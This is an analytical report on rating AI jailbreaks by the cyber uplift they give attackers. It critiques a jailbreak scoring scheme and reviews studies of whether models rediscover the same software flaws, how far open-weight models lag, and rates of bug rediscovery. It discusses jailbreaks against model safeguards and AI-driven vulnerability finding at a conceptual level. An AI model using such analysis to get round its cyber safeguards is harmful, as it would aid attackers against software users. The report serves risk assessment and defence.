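- Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if, for instance, it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. A rival's release doesn't change whether a model meets that description. However, the framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed and acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
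- Google DeepMind's baseline, a world without generative AI, stays put, so small increases add up where everyone can see them. The drawback is that it becomes less useful for ranking jailbreaks. Measured against a world without AI, even the exploit demonstration that Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce counts as some uplift.

A rating could measure a jailbreak against both a moving baseline and a fixed one. With the moving baseline, a developer can judge whether fixing the jailbreak immediately would deprive attackers of anything. If it would not, a hasty fix mainly hurts defenders, as Anthropic's tightened classifier did by blocking more harmless coding work. With the fixed baseline, a government can judge how far attackers as a whole have advanced. Anthropic offers CJS for both purposes, but the draft uses only the moving baseline.

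Part of the rise in the baseline may be harmless, since defenders get the same tools. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), today's advanced capabilities may later become "commonplace defensive practice". If defenders find and patch flaws faster than attackers can use them, a higher baseline need not mean more successful attacks. This argument works for software whose owners patch promptly, but much less well for systems that nobody maintains.

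FAR.AI proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards that does not depend on uplift. It consists of defences that at least one leading developer already runs, and it would apply to every developer of comparable models, so a company could no longer justify weak safeguards by pointing to a rival's. The standard offers less for open-weight models, because a developer has little control over a model that other people run on their own machines.

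### When one flaw matters more than the total

Adding the scores on the four axes can also rank a jailbreak below one that most security teams would treat as less urgent. Suppose a confidential jailbreak finds one catastrophic flaw in software that half the internet uses, and nothing else. It could get the top score of 4 for capability gain, but it gets 0 for breadth because it works on a single vulnerability, and 0 for discoverability because the finder kept it secret. If it is also hard to reproduce, its total is 4. A jailbreak that scores 2 for gain and 1 on each of the other axes has a total of 5, so it ranks above the first.

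Adding the scores is defensible if each point on an axis stands for a fixed multiple of risk, because adding points then multiplies risks. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic in spirit, which fits this reading. A zero for breadth would then sensibly mean "one target" rather than "no harm". This reading also explains why capability gain needs its own stopping rule, since no sum of the other three scores could otherwise bring the risk to zero. But the draft does not show that a point of breadth and a point of gain multiply the risk by the same amount. If they don't, the sum can rank jailbreaks in the wrong order.

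Anthropic's main remedy is that it can raise the final level. Its first example, a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software, is very close to the hypothetical one here. The company says this could justify a higher level even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. It also mentions jailbreaks with no near-term fix and jailbreaks that combine with other open findings into something materially worse.

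A rater can raise the level set by the initial score but never lower it. This stops a developer from arguing for a lower level after the scores are in, but the developer can still choose low scores at the start or decide against raising the level. The most important cases therefore depend on the judgement of the developer, which has the most to lose from a high rating.

The upgrade may also conflict with the stopping rule. Suppose three jailbreaks each provide only what existing tools already do, but together they complete an attack that none of those tools can. Each has zero gain on its own, so scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic does not specify whether a rater may still raise a finding after that. Scoring the combination as a single jailbreak would solve this, if someone notices that the three belong together.

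Discoverability raises a similar doubt. Keeping a jailbreak confidential lowers its score, but secrecy doesn't protect anyone if other people can easily find the jailbreak. AI Frontiers cites research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. For models like those, secrecy should lower the score very little. The draft allows for this by giving full marks to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, but a rater would have to test how easy it is to find, not just ask who knows about it.

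### What the axes leave out

Two jailbreaks with identical scores can carry different risks, depending on what the model is connected to. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer-service chatbot with a model that can act on a company's live systems without supervision. It expects any jailbreak score to need this context, and doubts that most organisations will supply it, since few did so for CVSS. The context matters less when an attacker uses Fable 5 on his own computer to search code, because the risk then comes from the information he gets from the model.

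None of the axes measures whether anyone will carry out the attack. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) makes the same criticism of capability tests in general. It gives historical examples of capabilities that received a lot of security research but never became practical threats, and argues that analysts should combine capability with operational factors and likely impact. CJS covers some of the operational factors through ease of weaponization and discoverability, but an attacker who has the technique may have no use for the result or may already have an easier way in.

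The main development since July is a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed in November 2026. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Capability gain is still part of the rating, so raters still need to agree on a baseline. The Forum represents several developers instead of one, which should make scores easier to compare between companies, but its members are still rating their own products.

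## Tests of whether other models find the same flaws

Anyone who rates a jailbreak has to judge whether attackers could have found the same flaws without it. The direct way to check is a rediscovery test, in which other models search the same code and a judge counts how many of the flaws they find. Anthropic's June 2026 comparison was a rough test of this kind. Since April, outside researchers have run more careful ones on flaws found by Mythos Preview and other AI systems. In some of these tests every model found the flaw, and in others almost none did. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers set up the tests.

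### How a rediscovery test works

1. The tester saves a copy of the software from before the fix, so that every model searches the same flawed code.
2. The models get the code, but not the CVE number, the description of the flaw or the patch.
3. Each model searches several times. Its output is partly random, so it can find a flaw on one run and miss it on the next.
4. A judge who doesn't know which model wrote a report compares it with the answer. The report counts only if it identifies the same path through the code, the same underlying mistake, the same condition that an attacker controls and the same impact.

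Strict scoring matters because a long file usually has many places that look suspicious. A model that reports a problem in the right file may have found a different flaw or flagged code that has no flaw.

These tests measure a rediscovery rate, r, the share of the flaws that the other models found. If the flaws came from a jailbroken model, 1 − r is the share that only the jailbreak supplied. An error that raises r therefore makes the jailbreak look less harmful than it is, and one that lowers r makes it look more harmful.

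### HoF-Bench: 95 flaws and ten cheap models

Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) followed this design closely in *HoF-Bench*. They work for AISLE, which sells an AI vulnerability scanner, and their benchmark consists of 95 published CVEs that AISLE credits to its own systems. The flaws come from eight open-source projects, some of which, such as the encryption library OpenSSL and the download tool curl, had already been through years of human review and fuzzing.

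The team tested ten models, five open-weight and five small, cheap versions of commercial models. Each model searched for each flaw eight times, four with a short AI-written briefing on the code and four without, for a total of 7,600 runs. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, served as the judge.

The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws in four runs. The weakest, Mistral Small 4, found 38 at best. Together, the ten models found 85 across both sets of runs. How hard a flaw was to find depended heavily on the programming language, as the results with the briefing show.

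| Language | Flaws | Found by the median model | Found by the best model | Missed by every model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

Simecek and colleagues suggest a reason, which they call speculation. In a JavaScript or PHP web application, the point where untrusted input enters is usually visible in the file. The C flaws often depend on conditions set up across many functions, so the evidence lies outside the code the model is shown.

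Repetition helped a lot, since a single run found on average 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four runs. Mixing models helped more. Twelve runs split among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while four runs of GPT-5.6 Luna found 65 for $128. An attacker can mix models too, so a jailbreak should be compared with everything the attacker could run for the same money. If a jailbreak had produced these 95 flaws, comparing it with Luna alone would suggest that 30 of them could be found only with the jailbreak, but comparing it with all ten models would reduce that number to 10.

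These rates are probably too high for an attacker who starts with nothing. For each flaw, the researchers pointed the models to one to seven files, typically about 900 lines in total. The CVEs were public, so the models may have seen some answers in training. The choice of flaws also helped the models, because the sample included only flaws that AISLE's systems can find, and the test scanner follows the same broad design as an earlier AISLE tool.

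However, the team left out the strongest public models, which might have found some of the missing ten. AISLE also has a commercial interest in showing that cheap models do well inside a good scanner. The researchers disclose this and have published their data and run records, so others can check the scoring. No human has audited the judge, which comes from the same company as five of the ten models, including the best.

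### Six flaws linked to Mythos Preview

David and Gervais (2026), of University College London, reported far lower numbers in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. They chose six flaws that Anthropic had credited to Mythos Preview or that public evidence tied to it. The flaws were in the operating systems OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux, and in FFmpeg, a widely used media library. Each of three models got the file containing the flaw and tools for reading the code, and made three attempts per flaw.

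GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of its 18 attempts, Claude in 1 and the open-weight Kimi K2 in none. GPT-5.5's successes covered two of the six flaws. It also found a third by accident while searching the same file for a different flaw. David and Gervais recorded that find separately and did not count it as a success.

Two of the three scores are hard to use. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but its methods section gives the identifier claude-opus-4-20250514, which is Claude Opus 4 from May 2025. The Kimi K2 identifier is also for an older model, a preview version from July 2025. If the identifiers are right, the test compared GPT-5.5 with two models that were already about a year old, and it shows little about the models attackers could have used in May 2026.

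Three attempts per flaw are also too few to show that a model can't find it. If a model finds a flaw with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, then over k runs

P(found at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with p = 0.5 would still fail all three runs one time in eight. A model with p = 0.1 would fail all three 73% of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 50 runs. In HoF-Bench, repeated runs on the same flaw gave more similar results than independent runs would, so the formula overstates the benefit of repetition, but a few failed runs are still weak evidence that a model cannot succeed. Anthropic described a much longer search for Mythos Preview, with many copies of the model working in parallel, and David and Gervais say their result does not refute Anthropic's claims.

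The two studies' results are also closer when only flaws in C code are compared. All six Mythos-linked flaws are in C. GPT-5.5 found two of them (33%), and the median HoF-Bench model found 31% of the C flaws. Six flaws are too few to conclude much from the similar rates, but the studies do not clearly contradict each other.

### What pointing out the code is worth

Both teams gave the models the right files. Three teams have tested whether other models find one of the six flaws, an overflow in FreeBSD's code for authenticating network requests. They gave the models different amounts of help.

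Fort, AISLE's chief scientist and a co-author of HoF-Bench, gave small models only the flawed function and told them where its input came from (*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*). Semgrep, which also sells code scanners, describes two versions of the test in *Needles and haystacks* (2026), one with the whole file and one with only the function.

| What the models got | Who ran the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
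| The flawed function and a note on which data an attacker controls | Fort | 8 of 8 small models found the flaw on one try |
| The flawed function alone | Semgrep | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each explained the mistake in 8 of 8 runs |
| The whole file | Semgrep | GPT-5.4 explained it in 2 of 8 runs; Opus 4.6 named the right function in 7, but only after a wrong first answer |
| The flawed files and tools for reading code | David and Gervais | GPT-5.5 found it 3 times out of 3, Claude once, Kimi K2 never |

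In Fort's test, Kimi K2 found the flaw, but it missed it all three times when given the whole files, though the two tests may have used different versions. Narrowing the search from a file of thousands of lines to one function was the main reason the flaw was found.

Commentators including Bruce Schneier cited Fort's result as evidence against Anthropic's claims for Mythos. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objected that the models had been told where to look and what to look for. Fort replied in the comments that the critic was confusing small experiments with AISLE's record of finding unknown flaws in hardened software. His original post had said that the experiments did not test searching a whole project, so the dispute was mostly about how other people had read it. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, which used GPT-5.4 and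 Claude Opus 4.6, similarly found that public models already had the main building blocks, but that running them reliably was the harder part.

Fort argues that a scanner can solve the localization problem by cutting a project into pieces and sending every piece to a cheap model. In HoF-Bench, four runs of GPT-5.6 Luna cost about $1.35 per task, so covering 1,000 pieces of similar size would cost roughly $1,350, which would not stop a serious criminal group. But without the briefing, the ten models averaged about 1.75 different findings per task over four runs. If they reported at the same rate on ordinary code, where most pieces contain no serious flaw, the attacker would have about 1,750 reports to check.

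Most rediscovery tests can't measure how often models report flaws in sound code, because all the code in them is flawed. A model that called every function vulnerable would also have scored 8 out of 8 in Fort's test. After a reader raised this, Fort ran six of the models three times on each version of the FreeBSD function, before and after the patch. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed version, but also in 12 of the 18 on the fixed one. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

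Frontier models raise false alarms as well. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports a false positive rate of about 30% when the security company Palo Alto Networks searched its own products with Mythos and two other frontier models. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, said Mythos had found one low-severity bug in curl, along with several false positives. A comparison that counts only the cheap models' false alarms would therefore be biased against them.

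### Different models find different flaws

Schneier wrote in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, citing the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation. Even if two models are equally skilled, each may find flaws the other misses, in which case an attacker who already has one would still gain from the other. Two studies measured how much models' findings overlap by letting them search code whose flaws nobody had published.

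In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of models and software tools, twice each, on about 150 source code files that an initial screen had selected from a product in real use. After filtering and review, 265 distinct flaws remained. The best combination found 60.4% of them over its two runs. At least two models found about six in seven of the flaws, and the other 14.3% were each found by only one model.

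The overlap was much smaller in the Windows kernel, the core of Microsoft's operating system. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 12 compiled kernel components, without source code or any hint about where to look. To get credit, a model had to supply a program that crashed the system, and the researchers reran each program on fresh machines. Of the 70 distinct flaws that still caused a crash on a Windows version nine months newer, only 16 had been found by more than one model.

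Differences in setup explain part of the contrast. Galea Curmi and Wilde used more models, two runs per model and a short list of files, all of which raise the chance that two models find the same flaw. In the Windows test, each model made one attempt per component, and some components have tens of thousands of functions.

A model that misses a flaw in one run might find it in another, so low overlap does not show that the other models could not find the flaw. The models found the 70 flaws 110 times, counting each model separately. In 77 of those cases, another model had already looked at the same function by the same point in its budget and never reported a flaw there. In further runs with various analysis tools, GPT-6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, found 76 flaws that the main comparison had missed, and 58 of them appeared in only one run. Chance clearly decides much of what a model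 finds, so a single run of each model will make a jailbroken model's finds look more exclusive than they are.

Kim and colleagues also found a large gap between open-weight models and the strongest closed ones. The three open-weight models found 13 to 19 flaws each, counting flaws that Microsoft had since fixed. The flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI found 116, 56 and 25, respectively. GPT-6 Sol was still finding flaws quickly at the end, with 43 in the last third of its budget, whereas Grok 4.7 found one in its last third.

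A rediscovery test can also overstate uplift because an attacker rarely needs one particular flaw. Someone who wants to take over a Windows computer could use any flaw that allows it, including a different one found by a rival model. A strict test would still treat the jailbreak's find as entirely new. The substitute does have to be as useful, however. The judge in the Windows study put only 10 of the 110 finds in the two most serious classes, which can let an attacker run code or gain higher privileges. The rest would leak information or crash the machine.

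Whether models find the same flaws matters to defenders because patching one flaw does not fix another, even if both give an attacker the same access.

### How far open-weight models lag

The uplift may be temporary even where no open-weight model can yet find a flaw. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the published evidence up to November 2026, estimates how long other systems take to catch up. It dates the first system able to search a given piece of real software for flaws without human help, then the first public system and the first open-weight model to do the same. These are the lags in months.

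| Accuracy of the reports | Any public system | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Most are correct | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| As accurate as an expert's, about nine in ten | 8.9 | 13.7 |

Lbath and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits, because they are based on the first documented use, and a model may have had the ability for months before anyone published a result. The figures are also sensitive to individual sources. Leaving out the earliest source at one end of the comparison reduces the 8.9-month figure to 0.2 months.

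Benchmark scores suggest a shorter delay. On 12 security benchmarks, the review found that open-weight models reached closed models' scores about eight months later. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months the institute measured through most of 2025. The open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short security tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

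AISI warns that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 followed in August 2026. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged it to be about four months behind the American frontier, so the gap had not widened by then.

These lags are in general skill, not in finding any particular flaw, but they give a rough estimate of the head start a jailbreak provides. It is between four months and a little over a year if the jailbreak unlocks a frontier model's full ability, and shorter if it unlocks less. What an attacker can do with that head start depends on how quickly defenders find and patch the same flaws.

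### Which way each error pushes the estimate

The tests err in both directions. In this table, the baseline means the tools that a jailbroken model has to beat.

| Choice in the test | Effect on the baseline | Effect on estimated uplift | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing out the file or function | Looks stronger | Too low | HoF-Bench, Fort, Semgrep, David and Gervais |
| Using flaws that models may have seen in training | Looks stronger | Too low | HoF-Bench |
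| Ignoring false alarms when crediting a match | Looks stronger | Too low | Fort's original test |
| Using flaws that a similar scanner found | Looks stronger | Too low | HoF-Bench |
| Few attempts | Looks weaker | Too high | David and Gervais, the Windows study |
| Old models, or no frontier models | Looks weaker | Too high | David and Gervais, HoF-Bench |
| Basic prompts and tools | Looks weaker | Too high | Semgrep |

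Effort in prompting matters most for weaker models. Galea Curmi and Wilde compared a one-line request to look for vulnerabilities with a detailed prompt and a map of how the program's functions call one another. The detailed prompt and map raised the severity-weighted number of finds by 86% for the small open-weight model Gemma and by 36% for GLM-5.1, but by only 2% for GPT-5.5. A tester who gives every model the same basic prompt therefore underestimates the weaker models most, and those are the models that an attacker without a jailbreak is likely to use. A tester can also make the opposite mistake of refining the prompt until a model finds a flaw the tester already knows about, which an attacker looking for an unknown flaw can't do.

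Answers in the training data are harder to detect. The Windows researchers compared the dates of Microsoft's fixes with each model's training cutoff, or with its release date if its developer had not published a cutoff. At most 27 of 248 finds, or 11%, could have come from a fix that was already public. The models were also about as likely to find flaws fixed after their cutoffs as flaws fixed before, although the margin of error was wide. HoF-Bench has no such check. The apparent mislabelling in David and Gervais's study helps here, because models from 2025 can't have read about Mythos.

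The errors can't simply be added up to correct a score, because nobody has measured most of them on the same flaws. Fort's 8 out of 8 is the easiest result to interpret, since nearly every choice in that test favoured the models. It supports the claim that small models can recognise a fairly simple flaw when shown it, but not that they would have found it. HoF-Bench is better evidence that cheap models can find many of the flaws that AI scanners report, particularly in web applications. The evidence is weaker for C code, and no published test has run the best public models on a large set of C flaws with enough attempts.

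### What a sound test of a jailbreak would need

None of these researchers tested a jailbreak. Such a test would start with everything the jailbroken model found, or a random sample of it, rather than a few chosen examples. The other models should search for the flaws before anyone discloses them or the software's owners publish a fix, so that the models can't have memorised the answers. The tester would have to keep the flaws secret and report them promptly.

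The other models should also get the same starting point as the jailbroken model, whether that was a whole project or a particular file someone pointed it to.

The tester then needs several baselines:

- the same model with its safeguards on, to show what the jailbreak itself added;
- the best public models, both with safeguards and with known jailbreaks;
- the best open-weight models, with good prompts and tools, alone and in combination;
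- fuzzers and static analysers, run by someone who knows how to use them.

None of the tests described here scored the older, non-AI tools separately. This omission could exaggerate uplift most in C code, where the models do worst and fuzzers are good at finding memory errors. However, years of fuzzing had already failed to find the flaws in OpenSSL and curl, so another fuzzer might well miss them too. Smaller projects may never have been fuzzed for that long, and only testing would show whether fuzzers can find their flaws.

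The jailbroken model should repeat its own search as well. Suppose it finds a particular flaw in 6 out of 10 new runs and an open-weight model finds it in 2 out of 10. A yes-or-no test would say that both can find it, whereas a test with one run each might say that only the jailbroken model can. Cost gives a more useful comparison. If a run costs c and succeeds with probability p, then on average

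cost per find = c ÷ p

Finding the flaw would cost about $8 with the jailbroken model, at $5 a run, and $10 with the open-weight model, at $2 a run. The jailbreak would have saved the attacker about $2, provided that checking the reports costs the same for both models.

That condition often fails, so the tester should include clean code in the test and count how many false reports an attacker would have to check before reaching a real flaw. If each false report takes an hour to rule out, labour could easily cost more than computing. The tester should also record whether the baseline found a different flaw that would give an attacker the same access, because a test that counts only exact matches would miss it.

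Someone with no stake in the result should run the test, publish the prompts and every attempt, and repeat it with newer models every few months. If the lags measured so far hold, an open-weight model could match a frontier model's general skill within a year, and it would probably rediscover more of the same flaws.

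## Field records of independent rediscovery

Field records show how often a second party independently found a flaw that someone else had already found, whereas laboratory tests such as the one by Simecek and colleagues show whether a model can find a known flaw under conditions the tester chose. The two main field studies date from 2017, before AI tools could search code well. One estimated a yearly rediscovery rate of about 6%, and the other estimated 10% to 22% depending on the software. The dispute at the time was about intelligence agencies keeping some flaws secret in the hope that nobody hostile would find them too. The same rates bear on how long an attacker would have a flaw from a jailbroken model before others found it.

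### A private stock of zero-days

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied 207 exploits built between 2002 and 2016 by a private research group, which they call BUSBY and do not identify. About 40% of the underlying flaws had since become public. BUSBY itself had disclosed eight of these, so outsiders account for about 36%.

To get a yearly rate, they assumed that the owner of such a stock would regularly discard flaws that had become public. They divided the 14 years into equal periods, removed the public flaws at the end of each one, and calculated the share of the stock removed. The median was 5.76% for one-year periods and 0.87% for 90-day periods. The yearly figures varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points.

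The study's other headline result, an average life of 6.9 years, implies a higher rate. It comes from a model in which a flaw runs the same risk of becoming public at every moment. On that assumption, the share that becomes public within a year is

1 − e^(−1/6.9) ≈ 13.5%

The 5.76% and 13.5% figures differ partly because 5.76% is a median of uneven years and partly because the samples differ. The sample for the yearly rate includes flaws that disappeared when developers rewrote the code and some whose status was uncertain. The average life is based on 127 exploits whose flaws were clearly either still secret or public. Leaving out the flaws that disappeared in rewrites probably makes 13.5% too high, since they had survived for a time undisclosed. The lower figure became the standard, and Lbath and colleagues still cited it in November 2026.

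People in the trade doubted that exploits last so long. A seller quoted in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* put the average shelf life at about one year and the maximum at three. His figures may include exploits that stopped working because the code changed, which researchers interviewed by Ablon and Bogart considered the most common cause of failure. BUSBY's records partly support his estimate. Seven of the nine exploits the group had bought from outsiders became public, after an average of less than a year and a half.

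### Duplicate reports to software makers

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used bug reports instead of a secret collection of flaws. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it to the software's maker, and counted it only once even if more duplicates followed. They included only flaws of high or critical severity, except in OpenSSL, where they also included medium ones.

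| Software | Period | Flaws | Flaws with a duplicate | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries made within a year came in the first month. After three months, the rediscovery rate was 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, compared with less than 1% in the RAND study.

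These are corrected figures. The first version, published in July 2017, put rediscovery at 15% to 20% within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Readers objected, and Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, conceded two mistakes. Many of the Chrome duplicates they counted came from Google's automated fuzzing system or from one person reporting the same bug repeatedly. They had also applied their rates to an estimate of the US National Security Agency's secret stock of vulnerabilities and concluded that rediscovery might explain up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They withdrew that claim because nobody outside government knows what kinds of flaws the agency keeps.

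One small piece of direct evidence about the NSA's stock of vulnerabilities comes from the Shadow Brokers, who published hacking tools taken from the agency in 2016 and 2017. Someone else had already found and used one of five serious flaws in the leak, and the software's maker had patched it. That would be a rediscovery rate of 20%, but Herr and colleagues advise scepticism because five flaws may not be typical of the whole stock.

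### Why the two rates differ

The studies counted different events. The RAND study counted flaws in a private collection that later became publicly known, whereas Herr and colleagues counted flaws that two parties reported to the same company. Bug reporters often search the same products, with the same tools and for the same rewards. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for different flaws and use different techniques, such as reading code by hand, while public bug hunters rely on fuzzers.

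BUSBY also kept only flaws it could build an exploit for, and many reported bugs don't meet that standard. More serious flaws seem to have fewer finders. The bug bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that its most severe category had a duplicate rate of 16.9%, against 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two categories.

Herr and colleagues thought these differences explained much of the gap but still considered RAND's rate too low. They noted that RAND's dataset was small and that nobody could check it because it was secret. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, had a more basic objection to both studies. The worry about keeping flaws secret is that a hostile agency will find them and also keep quiet, and neither dataset would show that. He thought RAND's figure might even overstate the danger, because rival agencies may search different software. Ablon (2017), in *Zero Days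 Thousands Of Nights*, a talk on the RAND research, acknowledged that comparing several private collections would have been ideal.

If a flaw found through a jailbreak is the sort that bounty hunters' tools turn up, the higher rates are a better guide. A subtle flaw that an expert can exploit is more like BUSBY's.

### What a rediscovery rate says about marginal risk

If a jailbroken model gave an attacker 100 flaws that nobody else knew about, about 94 would still be secret after a year at RAND's rediscovery rate, and about 78 at the Android rate. The lower the rate, the longer the attacker remains the only one who knows about them.

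The rediscovery rate also determines how often a patch takes a flaw away from attackers who have it or soon would. When the rate is low, most patches close holes that no attacker was about to use. Herr and colleagues apply two rates to the 287 flaws of high or critical severity recorded in Android in 2016. At 6%, other parties would also have found about 17 of them, and at 21.9%, about 63.

But a low rate is harder to interpret than a high one. Ablon and Bogart note that it could mean either that flaws are very hard to find or that software has so many of them that two searchers seldom find the same one. The jailbreak gave the attacker something valuable in the first case but added little in the second, because he could have used another flaw instead. The Windows kernel test, in which seven models found mostly different flaws, looks more like the second case, though few of those flaws were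 serious.

Who finds the flaw second also matters. A defender who finds it will report it, and the attacker's advantage shrinks as owners install the patch. If the second finder is another attacker, the marginal risk of the jailbreak falls because some of the victims would have been attacked anyway, but no one is safer.

### Duplicate reports since AI tools arrived

In early 2026, maintainers of open-source software began to describe different people reporting the same bugs. Willy Tarreau, who has long worked on the Linux kernel, said in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026) that the kernel's private security list had gone from two or three reports a week two years earlier to five to ten a day, most of them correct. Duplicate reports from different people now arrived daily, which he said had never happened before. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, also saw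 separate groups report the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*.

The kernel's developers changed their rules as a result. The Linux kernel documentation's *security bugs* requires anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as already public, because such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) was similarly tempted to stop using embargoes for flaws found with AI in the open-source projects he works on.

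It does not follow that AI tools are unusually likely to pick the same flaws. More reports produce more duplicates even if the tools are no more alike than before. Let p be the chance that two reports, picked at random, concern the same flaw. If p is small and a fix takes a week, the chance that a given report has a duplicate before the fix is roughly

(n − 1) × p

where n is the number of reports that week. With 3 reports a week it is 2p, and with 50 it is 49p, about 25 times as high. The number of matching pairs rises even faster, from 3p to 1,225p. Volume alone could therefore turn duplicates from a rarity into a daily event.

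A flaw reported to the Linux kernel in 2026 is much more likely to have a second finder within days than one reported in 2024. More searchers and more similar tools probably both contribute, but the cause makes little difference to marginal risk. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, blamed "different people finding the same things with the same tools", as quoted in Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*. Lbath and colleagues found that CVE records credited 2.6 times as many finders in 2026 as in 2025, most of them for the first time.

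Some duplicate reports are weaker evidence of independent rediscovery than they look. Tom's Hardware reports that maintainers often have to point bug reporters to fixes merged weeks earlier. Those flaws were already public, and a reporter's tool may have read the fix. An AI model is much less likely to have learned of a flaw from someone else's conversation. The developer Greg Dahlman pointed out that embargoes last 14 days at most, far less time than it takes to train a new model.

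### curl, PHP and Dirty Frag

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, described a similar flood of reports. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, that 15% to 16% were real vulnerabilities, and that very detailed duplicates had become common. According to etn.se's *New problem*, the same flaw can be reported several days in a row. By the time Stenberg wrote *ignore the slop*, he had seen hundreds of reports in a few months, all produced with some help from AI.

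Yet the tools did not all find the same flaws in curl. The Mythos scan in May 2026 found one confirmed vulnerability, but the project had twelve halfway through the same release cycle, so at least eleven came from other searches. AISLE reports that the wave of research after the scan led to a curl release with 18 CVEs, a record for the project. Mythos scanned curl only once, and the earlier tests showed how much a model can miss in one run. Other AI tools had also prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes in the months before the scan, so the flaws that several tools would have found may already have been fixed.

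The PHP flaw of October 2026 comes closest to a case in which attackers used a flaw that AI tools were also finding. According to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported it within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the embargo ended. The three reports are good evidence of rediscovery among people who disclose flaws, but poor evidence of independent discovery by attackers, who may have learned of the flaw from a leak.

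A broken embargo doesn't always mean that someone independently rediscovered the flaw. The finder of Dirty Frag, a Linux flaw from May 2026, had agreed with the kernel's developers to keep it secret until 12 May, but an outsider published it on 7 May. According to iTnews, the outsider used no AI and spotted the flaw by reading a public change to the code. He didn't know about the embargo, but his find depended on others' earlier work to fix the flaw.

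### The finders nobody counts

A duplicate appears in the records only if the second finder reports it before the fix becomes public, to a project that logs duplicates. Criminals and spies don't report what they find, and most researchers have no reason to report a flaw that already has a patch. Two finders discovered Heartbleed, a famous OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only one in its records.

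A rough correction shows how much this could matter. If only a share s of second finders end up in the records, and each flaw has at most one second finder, then

true rate = recorded rate ÷ s

If s is one half, the 12.7% rediscovery rate in Herr and colleagues' data corresponds to a true rate of about 25%. Nobody knows s, and it is probably lowest for the attackers whose discoveries matter most to marginal risk.

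The RAND data also omit rediscoveries that were never made public. A flaw that BUSBY's researchers believed to be secret may have been in several other private collections, but it would have counted as undiscovered until somebody made it public.

Outside researchers can't be sure their own finds are new, because they can't see what others have reported privately. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mobile apps, reported flaws that were absent from the public record, and maintainers confirmed 12 as real. For this reason, it does not claim to have found any of them first. People sending bugs to the Linux kernel's private list couldn't see each other's reports either, and Torvalds responded by moving AI-found bugs off the list.

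Other errors raise the recorded rediscovery rate. Herr and colleagues note that some bounty hunters submit the same flaw under several names to collect extra rewards, and that one researcher's published findings lead others to examine the same code. Two people who run the same AI tool with similar prompts are also hardly independent in the usual sense. This lack of independence matters little for estimating uplift, since an attacker could run the same tool.

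The new duplicates are least informative about the flaws at issue in a jailbreak case. They come mostly from widely available tools, so they show that flaws those tools can find are soon found by more than one party. A flaw that only a restricted model can find would produce no duplicates until other models caught up. The records would also show no duplicates if attackers had found the flaw and kept quiet. Maintainers could make the records more useful by noting each duplicate's date, the tool used and whether a fix was already public. Lbath and colleagues also want records to name the tool behind each find, which few now do.

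## Tests of turning a flaw into an attack

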